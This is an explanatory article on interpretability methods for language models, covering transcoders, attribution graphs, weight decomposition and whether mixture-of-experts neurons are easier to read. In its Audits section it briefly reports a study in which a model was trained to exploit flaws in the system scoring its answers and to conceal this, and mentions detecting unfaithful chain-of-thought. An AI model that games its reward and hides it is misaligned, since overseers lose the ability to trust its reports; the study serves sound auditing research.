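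Sparsity shortens the list of neurons to examine for one token to about 2,000 across the 24 layers of T5-Base. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the list still has about 345,000 neurons, and most of them probably have other uses too. Researchers looking for circuits in such models therefore often work with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of single neurons.

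## Reverse engineering: circuits recovered from trained dense models

An SAE lists the features present at one point in a model. A circuit also includes the connections between features, which are hard to trace through a feed-forward layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own activation function. Tracing one feature through the layer means accounting for all of them, and the circuit soon becomes too large to use.

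They used a transcoder instead, which resembles an SAE but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, and a researcher can work out how strongly one feature affects another by comparing the first feature's output weights with the second's input weights.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

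$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

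Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, produce shorter circuits than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes.

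The transcoder's output is never exact, and the errors build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the real and predicted outputs at each layer. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) and the scaling factors that normalise the stream. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms differ for every input.

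### From features to a graph

With attention frozen, everything between one active feature and the next is linear. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much of its output reaches the target's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. If two other features contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the total is 3, and the Texas feature is active if its threshold is below that.

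These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the error terms. An error node affects other nodes but has no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards ends there.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

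$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes nine out of ten. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, this left 55 nodes. People then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

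### A worked circuit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

The graph contains both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a more direct one. In the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features for saying "Austin".

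A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

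Changes in the answer are better evidence than changes in other features, because the test does not force the answer to match the graph. During a test, the researchers hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph by construction.

To compute 36 + 59, Haiku uses one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. In the second path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers that end in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The tests support the existence of separate paths but do not confirm every detail of how they combine.

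### How much the graphs explain

Without error corrections, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235 active.

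A replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output an analyst can trace back to the prompt. On one example, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders, so even in the better graph, 39% of the influence could be traced only to error nodes. Error nodes can account for a much larger share on unusual text. When Haiku refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

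Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, so they don't show how readable the model is in general.

One reason for the failures is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it also followed "Aunt". The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them, so an invented answer may depend on an inactive feature that the graph doesn't show.

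Ameisen and colleagues also checked the edges collectively and found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The two models diverged over many layers, and the sizes of the replacement's effects became especially unreliable.

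Training a cross-layer transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models, would take an estimated 210 hours on one H100 GPU. A transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text, would take about 3,844 hours. The transcoder has to be trained only once for each model. Anthropic has released a library that computes the graphs.

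Later work has mostly made the method less laborious or extended it to more models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the human work of labelling supernodes, and *ADAG* (2026) forms and describes these groups automatically. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images, although human experts still derive the final circuit.

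### Decomposing the weights

Transcoder features are not parts of the original model, so finding a circuit among them does not directly show which weights to change. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into pieces, so that each input needs as few pieces as possible. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that this version took too much computation and depended too heavily on its settings to be practical. During training, their version removes random portions of the pieces that appear unneeded.

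Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on each token, with a value $g_c$ from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's predictions to stay about the same. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ therefore stays intact, while one with $g_c = 0$ may be kept, scaled down or removed.

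Some of the multipliers are random, and an adversarial search sets others to damage the output as much as possible. This catches subcomponents that cancel each other. If one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method must count both as necessary.

The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. Braun and colleagues measured its accuracy by finding the point in the original model's training when that model had the same loss.

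| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original reached this loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, plus random portions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with $g_c$ above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with $g_c$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So the subcomponents that the method marks as necessary omit much of what the model learned late in training. The decomposition is also fragile when a search looks for the most damaging removals among the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

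With the usual training methods, this decomposition matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did at the same level of sparsity, but the advantage disappeared when Braun and colleagues trained and tested both on the same objectives. A clearer advantage is that it also splits attention layers, which attribution graphs leave frozen. Most of the pieces that determine where the model attends span several attention heads. An online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises the possibility that the method cannot separate circuits in the same layer if all of them are active on every token.

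Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a cheaper route. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. The method needs only a sample of the layer's inputs, with no separate network to learn which units matter, and one variant works from the weights alone. On a matrix from GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, it reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while the alternatives needed about a million.

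They tested single matrices in GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. On tasks such as predicting a later year or the right pronoun, their circuits needed fewer connections than transcoders did for the same effect. Part of this advantage comes from counting connections, since their method is designed to remove them, while a transcoder feature connects to every input and output. But their circuits typically needed fewer units as well. They also compared their method with a modified form of parameter decomposition, because the original wasn't accurate enough on a single matrix.

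Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small. The accumulated errors raised the loss to 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch by the method of Gao and colleagues, reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The decomposition used only 20.6 million tokens, but the comparison favours it because it started from a model that OpenAI had already trained.

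The units are not unique, since a different text sample, starting point or level of sparsity could give different ones. Yan and colleagues also warn that their tests may miss rare cases that matter for safety.

### The model's circuit or the dictionary's?

If a different dictionary of features gives a different circuit, the circuit may reflect the dictionary rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initialisations disagree on most of their features. A circuit's level of detail is also partly arbitrary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. In larger transcoders, features like this were even narrower.

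In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined what transcoders learn reliably by comparing their features with the neurons of the layer each transcoder replaces. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many features were close copies of a single neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, these copies made up 5.9% of features but 58% of all feature activations. In the late layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, they made up 37.1% of features and 83% of activations.

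They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random start, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in each transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, copies of neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Even with a million features, only about 2% appeared in both runs. That is close to the 20,480 directions the layer's neurons already provide.

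The other features also matched the model's computation poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored the same, and the other features scored 0.05. In one of their two training setups, many of those other features had stayed close to their random starting directions.

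Raw neurons may be a better starting point than researchers assumed. Ameisen and colleagues had found them clearly worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. This gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the layer's output was less accurate. Arora and colleagues (2026), whose method *ADAG* uses, also found that circuits of raw neurons can, in some settings, be as sparse and faithful as circuits of learned features.

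There are good arguments in defence of dictionaries. Replacing the Texas features with California features makes the model answer "Sacramento", so the features affect its answer even if another training run would have found different ones. Transcoders also pick out some concepts that single neurons don't. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never. Early layers contain few neuron copies, so transcoders may be more useful there. Shabalin and Piotrowski also mainly tested single-layer transcoders, and made only a preliminary study of the cross-layer kind that Anthropic used.

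Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, but 24 of them only loosely resembled the neurons, and removing those alone had no noticeable effect. The transcoder had recovered the real circuit but also added features that play no part in it. An analyst could not have distinguished these from the real ones without the neuron study or the removal test.

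This problem may be less severe in parameter decomposition. When Braun and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas features split further in larger transcoders.

### Audits

Marks and colleagues tested auditing directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, and to avoid admitting it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three had access to the weights and training data, and they found the hidden objective using SAEs among other methods. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Anthropic's later circuit-tracing work included a case study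 that builds on this model.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski investigated why the replies of a released model, Gemma 3 27B, become distressed when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced this behaviour using raw neurons, and a language model then selected 41 whose outputs and typical activating text suggested apology or distress. Reversing and amplifying these neurons' outputs cut the share of clearly distressed conversations from 66% to 31% and left scores on two standard benchmarks unchanged.

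This investigation started from a known behaviour, as attribution graphs generally require. Each graph covers one prompt, so an auditor must know which prompts trigger a behaviour before tracing it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) partly addresses this by applying circuit tracing to the model's written reasoning, to check whether it matches what the model computed.

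Connections that hold for every prompt would help auditors more than prompt-specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues computed them from the transcoder's weights, but many of the strongest connections were between features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. The researchers got a readable map when they restricted the analysis to features active in two-digit addition. An auditor looking for unknown behaviour can't narrow the search this way.

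### Mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have only begun to apply these tools to MoE models. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert has 512 neurons, so the layer has 131,584 in total. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, or about two per neuron, one for each sign. Theirs copied only a quarter of the neurons, or 44% when they initialised the features to the neurons' directions. They recommend at least four features per neuron, which in practice means not using transcoders on MoE models.

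Using raw neurons avoids the problem. Neurons in experts that did not run have zero activation, so they drop out of the graph. The main added step is summing the neurons' influence within each expert.

Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 23 short prompts on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has one shared expert and 128 routed experts per layer and uses 8 of the routed ones per token. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every expert has equal influence and close to 1 when one expert has nearly all of it. The index averaged 0.92, whereas it would have been 0.62 if the eight chosen experts had shared the influence equally. Two experts typically had more than half of the routed experts' influence.

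This is encouraging for anyone hoping to locate a behaviour in a few experts, but in most layers the routed experts together had less influence than the shared expert, which runs on every token. In the last five layers, pruning removed all of the routed experts' neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know whether routed experts matter less there or the attribution method underestimates them.

The graph may also miss the routing step. If the analysis treats the choice of experts as fixed, as it does attention patterns, it can't explain why the router chose them. *RouterInterp* (2026) approaches that question separately by predicting routing from SAE features.

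## Side-by-side comparisons: are expert neurons easier to read than dense ones?

Tracing circuits through raw neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did in Gemma 4, is useful only if people can tell what those neurons respond to. Elhage and colleagues expected neurons in MoE experts to be easier to interpret, because routing should make them less likely to share features. Several researchers have since applied the same measurements to dense and MoE models to find out how much routing helps.

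### Toy networks with experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of sparse features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. In the MoE version, a router picks experts, each with its own small set of dimensions, and combines their outputs.

Given 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions represented 10, and an MoE network with three experts of two dimensions each represented 8. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, whereas only features in the same expert could interfere in the MoE network.

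To compare superposition across networks, Chaudhari and colleagues count features per dimension. A fully represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so an expert's squared weights add up to roughly the number of features it represents. The measure combines this over $E$ experts, of which $k$ run at a time:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $W^e$ holds the weights of expert $e$, $m$ is its number of dimensions and $p_e$ is its average share of use. A value above 1 means superposition. With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the value was highest for the dense network and fell as the dimensions were split among 4, 10 and then 20 experts.

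The fraction of experts in use stayed between 0.20 and 0.25, so this trend reflects the number of experts and is weak evidence about the effect of sparser routing. The number of active experts also rose from 1 to 5, and the formula divides by that number. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts, where $k = 1$, is therefore the easiest to interpret.

The experts were cleaner partly because they represented fewer features. The dense network used superposition to store more features and rebuilt its inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In theory, an MoE network could avoid superposition without this loss by having one expert for every possible combination of active features, but with 100 features and three active at a time, it would need 161,700 experts.

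Dense toy networks can also change abruptly as a feature becomes rarer or more important, with the feature jumping from being ignored to having its own dimension or sharing one. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for these jumps in networks with two or three features and up to three experts, only one of which was active at a time. They found the sharp boundaries that Elhage and colleagues had reported when there was a single expert, but gradual changes when there were more. In the networks with several experts, one expert tended to represent the most important feature cleanly. Active parameters were kept equal in this experiment, so networks with more experts had more parameters in total, which explains at least some of the reduced sharing.

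Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features interfere little with each other. Such a feature can still be spread over several neurons, so these results are weaker evidence about single neurons than the word suggests. Even by this standard, 461 of 1,000 experts in one set of networks represented no feature cleanly, and 387 represented only one. The features an expert represented cleanly depended on which ones the router sent it at the start of training.

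Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their features are synthetic and independent, that most of their experiments run one expert at a time, and that nothing in the experiments resembles attention or predicting text. They also say that their methods don't scale naturally to larger models.

### One dictionary for two language models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models, one dense and one MoE, with five layers each and the same number of active parameters. They trained both on the same billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories.

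They compared the two with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reads both models' activations on the same token. It produces one list of feature strengths $f_i$ and rebuilds each model's activations from that list with a separate decoder:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{dense}} = \sum_i f_i\,W_i^{\text{dense}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{MoE}} = \sum_i f_i\,W_i^{\text{MoE}}$$

If a feature matters for only one model, its decoder vector for the other should be close to zero. The score for each feature is

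$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert - \lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert,\ \lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

A feature with a vector of length 1.0 in the dense model and 0.2 in the MoE model scores 0.9, which counts as dense-only.

| Kind of feature | Score | Number | How often the features are active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
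| MoE-only | Below 0.3 | 910 | More often than shared features |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | |
| Dense-only | Above 0.7 | 3,226 | Less often than shared features |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model has more specialised representations and that the dense model spreads information over broader, general-purpose features. The last column fits poorly with this conclusion. A feature for German legal terms is active less often than one for nouns, so we would expect the MoE model's features to be active less often if they were more specialised, but the dense model's features are the rarer ones. Reading the text that activates the features could show which are more specialised, but Chaudhari and colleagues leave that to future work.

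The counts are also uncertain. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore forced some features to use the same direction in both models. Some of the other features that scored as shared still pointed in opposite directions in the two models. The scores didn't form three separate peaks, so moving the cut-offs would change the counts. The crosscoder is trained on a whole layer's output, so it can't show whether any single expert or neuron is readable.

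### Probing twelve released models

The most direct evidence on neurons comes from Herbst and colleagues (ICML 2026). They tested six dense and six MoE models with $k$-sparse probing, which measures how few neurons are needed to detect a concept ($k$ is the number of neurons here, not experts). Their 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 elements of code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit.

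Take the concept "superscript". They collected 5,000 tokens, half of them superscripts, and recorded each neuron's activation $h_j$ on every token. They then ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between the two halves:

$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{superscript}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{other}]\,\right|$$

A simple classifier learned to recognise superscripts from the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64, on three quarters of the tokens. It was scored on the remaining quarter by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of superscripts it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. This was done for every layer of a dense model and for every expert in every layer of an MoE model, and only the best layer or expert was kept. Each expert's classifier used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert.

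MoE models beat dense models of similar active size on nearly every concept. The gap was largest at $k = 1$, where a single expert neuron often scored almost perfectly and the best dense neuron did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE model with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, so total parameters alone don't explain the gap. Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which had the least sparse routing, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B but still beat its dense counterparts.

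Herbst and colleagues infer that sparse routing makes neurons monosemantic, but the way they chose and tested the neurons could produce much of the same pattern. The table shows how many experts the search covered, counting every layer as an MoE layer, and how many of the 5,000 tokens each expert would receive if the load were even.

| Model | Fraction of experts used | Experts searched | Tokens per expert |
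| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 1,250 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 768 | 625 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.13 | 1,024 | 625 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | 1,848 | about 450 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | 3,055 | about 310 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | about 310 |

The dense models offered only 16 to 36 layers to choose from, and each layer saw all 5,000 tokens.

The best of many candidates tends to score higher than the best of a few, even when the candidates are equally good on average. Suppose the layers of OLMo-7B and the experts of OLMoE both had a mean score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 32 layers would score about 0.80 on average, and the best of 1,024 experts about 0.86. The number of experts searched also closely tracks how sparse the routing is, so the same effect could create the trend across MoE models. It may not explain the whole trend, because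 the search also covers the neurons inside each expert. Mixtral scored lower than Qwen3 even though it has 3.7 million neurons to choose from, not far below Qwen3's 4.7 million.

The small samples make this worse. A quarter of 310 tokens is about 78, and on a test that size an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a dense layer. Herbst and colleagues describe only one split of the data, so they presumably chose the best expert using the same test scores they report. If so, the reported score for the best expert could be inflated by chance on its 78 tokens.

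The routing filter also changes the mix of tokens. Half of the original sample is superscripts, but an expert that specialises in mathematics might receive 90% superscripts. A classifier that always answers "superscript" gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced sample and 0.95 on that expert's tokens. Unless Herbst and colleagues rebalanced the tokens after filtering, which they don't mention, a near-perfect score could come from the router and not from the neuron. The filter can also make the task harder, since the tokens that reach one expert may resemble each other. Herbst and colleagues defend the filter as a way to measure what the expert represents after the router's coarse sorting. That is reasonable to measure, but the dense models had no such filter.

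Even in a fair test, a high score at $k = 1$ would show only that one neuron is enough to detect the concept. A neuron that responds to both superscripts and recipes would get a perfect score on superscripts if the sample contained no recipes. Calling the neuron monosemantic would require checking what else activates it in ordinary text.

The result is still useful to a researcher who wants a neuron for a known concept. The number of candidates searched doesn't matter for that purpose, and the MoE models do seem to offer more good matches. The claim that a typical expert neuron is easier to read than a typical dense neuron needs different evidence.

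The models also differ in ways other than routing. Herbst and colleagues matched them by active parameters and, where they could, by family, but the developers trained them separately. Pythia-12B, the only dense model close to Mixtral in active size, has a different activation function from the other models. Mixtral is the only model they ran at reduced numerical precision, and it is the least sparse point in their trend.

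### A near-replication

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, applied the same kind of probing to 20 concepts about how a user wants to be answered, such as formally or casually. They compared OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral each with a dense model of similar active size. The MoE models again scored higher, including at $k = 1$, and the gap was wider when both models came from the same family.

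Islam and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on positive and negative tokens, so always giving the same answer scores 50% however unbalanced the classes are. They also had about 100,000 tokens per concept, enough for a Qwen3 expert with an even load to receive over 6,000. Unbalanced classes and tiny samples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap that Herbst and colleagues found.

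The comparison still searches for the best expert, which Islam and colleagues acknowledge favours MoE models, most of all at $k = 1$. They choose the expert on test data and report its test scores, and they present this as a way to reduce the problem, but it adds to the bias. Scoring the expert on a third set of tokens, unused until it was chosen, would remove the part of the bias that comes from luck. They also note that the dense and MoE models differ in their training data, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of architecture and training.

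Their labels are noisy too. Each token gets its "formal" or "casual" label from the request behind the whole reply, even if the token is "the". Each class comes from about 100 queries, so a neuron's activation might differ between the classes partly because the queries happen to cover different subjects.

In a second test, Islam and colleagues fine-tuned the models to follow such preferences and trained crosscoders on each model before and after fine-tuning. In the OLMo and Qwen families, fine-tuning added features that were more distinct from the original model's activations in the MoE model than in the dense one. Between Mixtral and Llama-2-13B, the added features were more distinct in Llama, the dense model.

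### Labelling whole experts

If an expert's neurons are readable and the router sends it related tokens, the expert as a whole might have a role that one sentence can describe. Herbst and colleagues tested this on about 1,100 experts from 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran 2 million tokens of varied text through the models in snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert $E_i$ they ranked the snippets $s$ by the largest vector that the expert added to the residual stream:

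$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

The routing weight $g_i$ alone would not do, because the router can pick an expert that then adds almost nothing.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of an expert's top 40 snippets and the words the expert's output promoted most, then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A second copy saw only the label and 20 new snippets, 10 from the same top 40 and 10 from other experts, and judged which snippets fitted the label. Most labels reached an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. Some labels failed because they were too narrow. For example, an expert that was active before many kinds of verbs was labelled "achievement and overcoming verbs", and the label scored 0.18.

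Herbst and colleagues sort the experts into four kinds.

| Kind | Usual position | Example | What it does, by its label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morphological | Early layers | OLMoE layer 1, expert 57 | Completes chemical and biological terms such as those in "-amine" |
| Syntactic | Middle layers | ERNIE layer 15, expert 0 | Continues phrases after "and" or "or" |
| Semantic | Middle to late layers | OLMoE layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes the vocabulary of patents and legal documents |
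| Operational | Late layers | OLMoE layer 15, expert 17 | Closes brackets in LaTeX |

They also report "hyper-specialised" experts, including one in Qwen3 for the provinces and districts of Iran and one in OLMoE for the rules of role-playing games. They conclude that experts carry out narrow tasks, rather than covering broad subjects such as biology or simply responding to particular tokens.

They support this by grouping the model's vocabulary into clusters and measuring, from 0 to 1, how far each expert's mix of clusters departs from its layer's average. With 5,000 clusters, the bracket-closing expert scores 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for the tokens it promotes, so it receives a broad mix of tokens but promotes a narrower one. This is good evidence about its output. But they also treat the rise in scores from 10 clusters to 5,000 as a sign of narrow tasks, even though finer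 clusters tend to raise any expert's score, because merging clusters can only hide differences.

To test whether the labels describe what experts do to the output, Herbst and colleagues took 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. From each expert's label, Gemini wrote 20 sentences containing a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They then estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight of the 64. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

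The expert ran consistently on its own sentences, so the labels predict routing. The evidence about the expert's effect on the output is weaker. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and helps the target at all is in the top eight. An expert with an even load would be idle on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% is roughly what we would expect by chance. The test also estimates the expert's direct contribution to the output without removing the expert. Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they recommend that others check labels with ablations.

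The labels describe the extremes of what an expert does. An OLMoE expert with an even load would process 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label is based on 20 snippets. The Qwen3 expert labelled for Iranian districts must mostly process other text, unless the router rarely uses it, because those districts are mentioned far too rarely to make up an even load. Herbst and colleagues report that the role-playing expert mostly receives words like "and" and "of".

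*RouterInterp*, also from ICML 2026, uses the same labelling method and tests the labels on ordinary routing. For each expert, the scorer judged 15 snippets in which the router had selected the expert for at least one token and 85 in which it had not. The average F1 was 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where 19% of the labels scored zero. A list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored higher than the labels on OLMoE, at 0.342.

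The paper warns against comparing these scores directly with the originals, because it used a stricter scorer and a different mix of examples. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test and 0.26 in this one. Against those baselines, the labels are good descriptions of an expert's strongest effects but poor descriptions of when it runs, which *RouterInterp* attributes to experts covering several unrelated topics. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" gives an auditor reason to inspect that expert when brackets go wrong, but the expert may do other things too.

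### What a matched experiment would need

Some of the doubts about the probing results would be easy to check. The code repository for the study by Herbst and colleagues, *MoE_analysis* (jerryy33), includes the probing results for all twelve models. If those files include a score for every expert, anyone could compare typical experts with typical dense layers, or draw 32 experts at random from OLMoE and see how much of OLMoE's lead over OLMo-7B remains.

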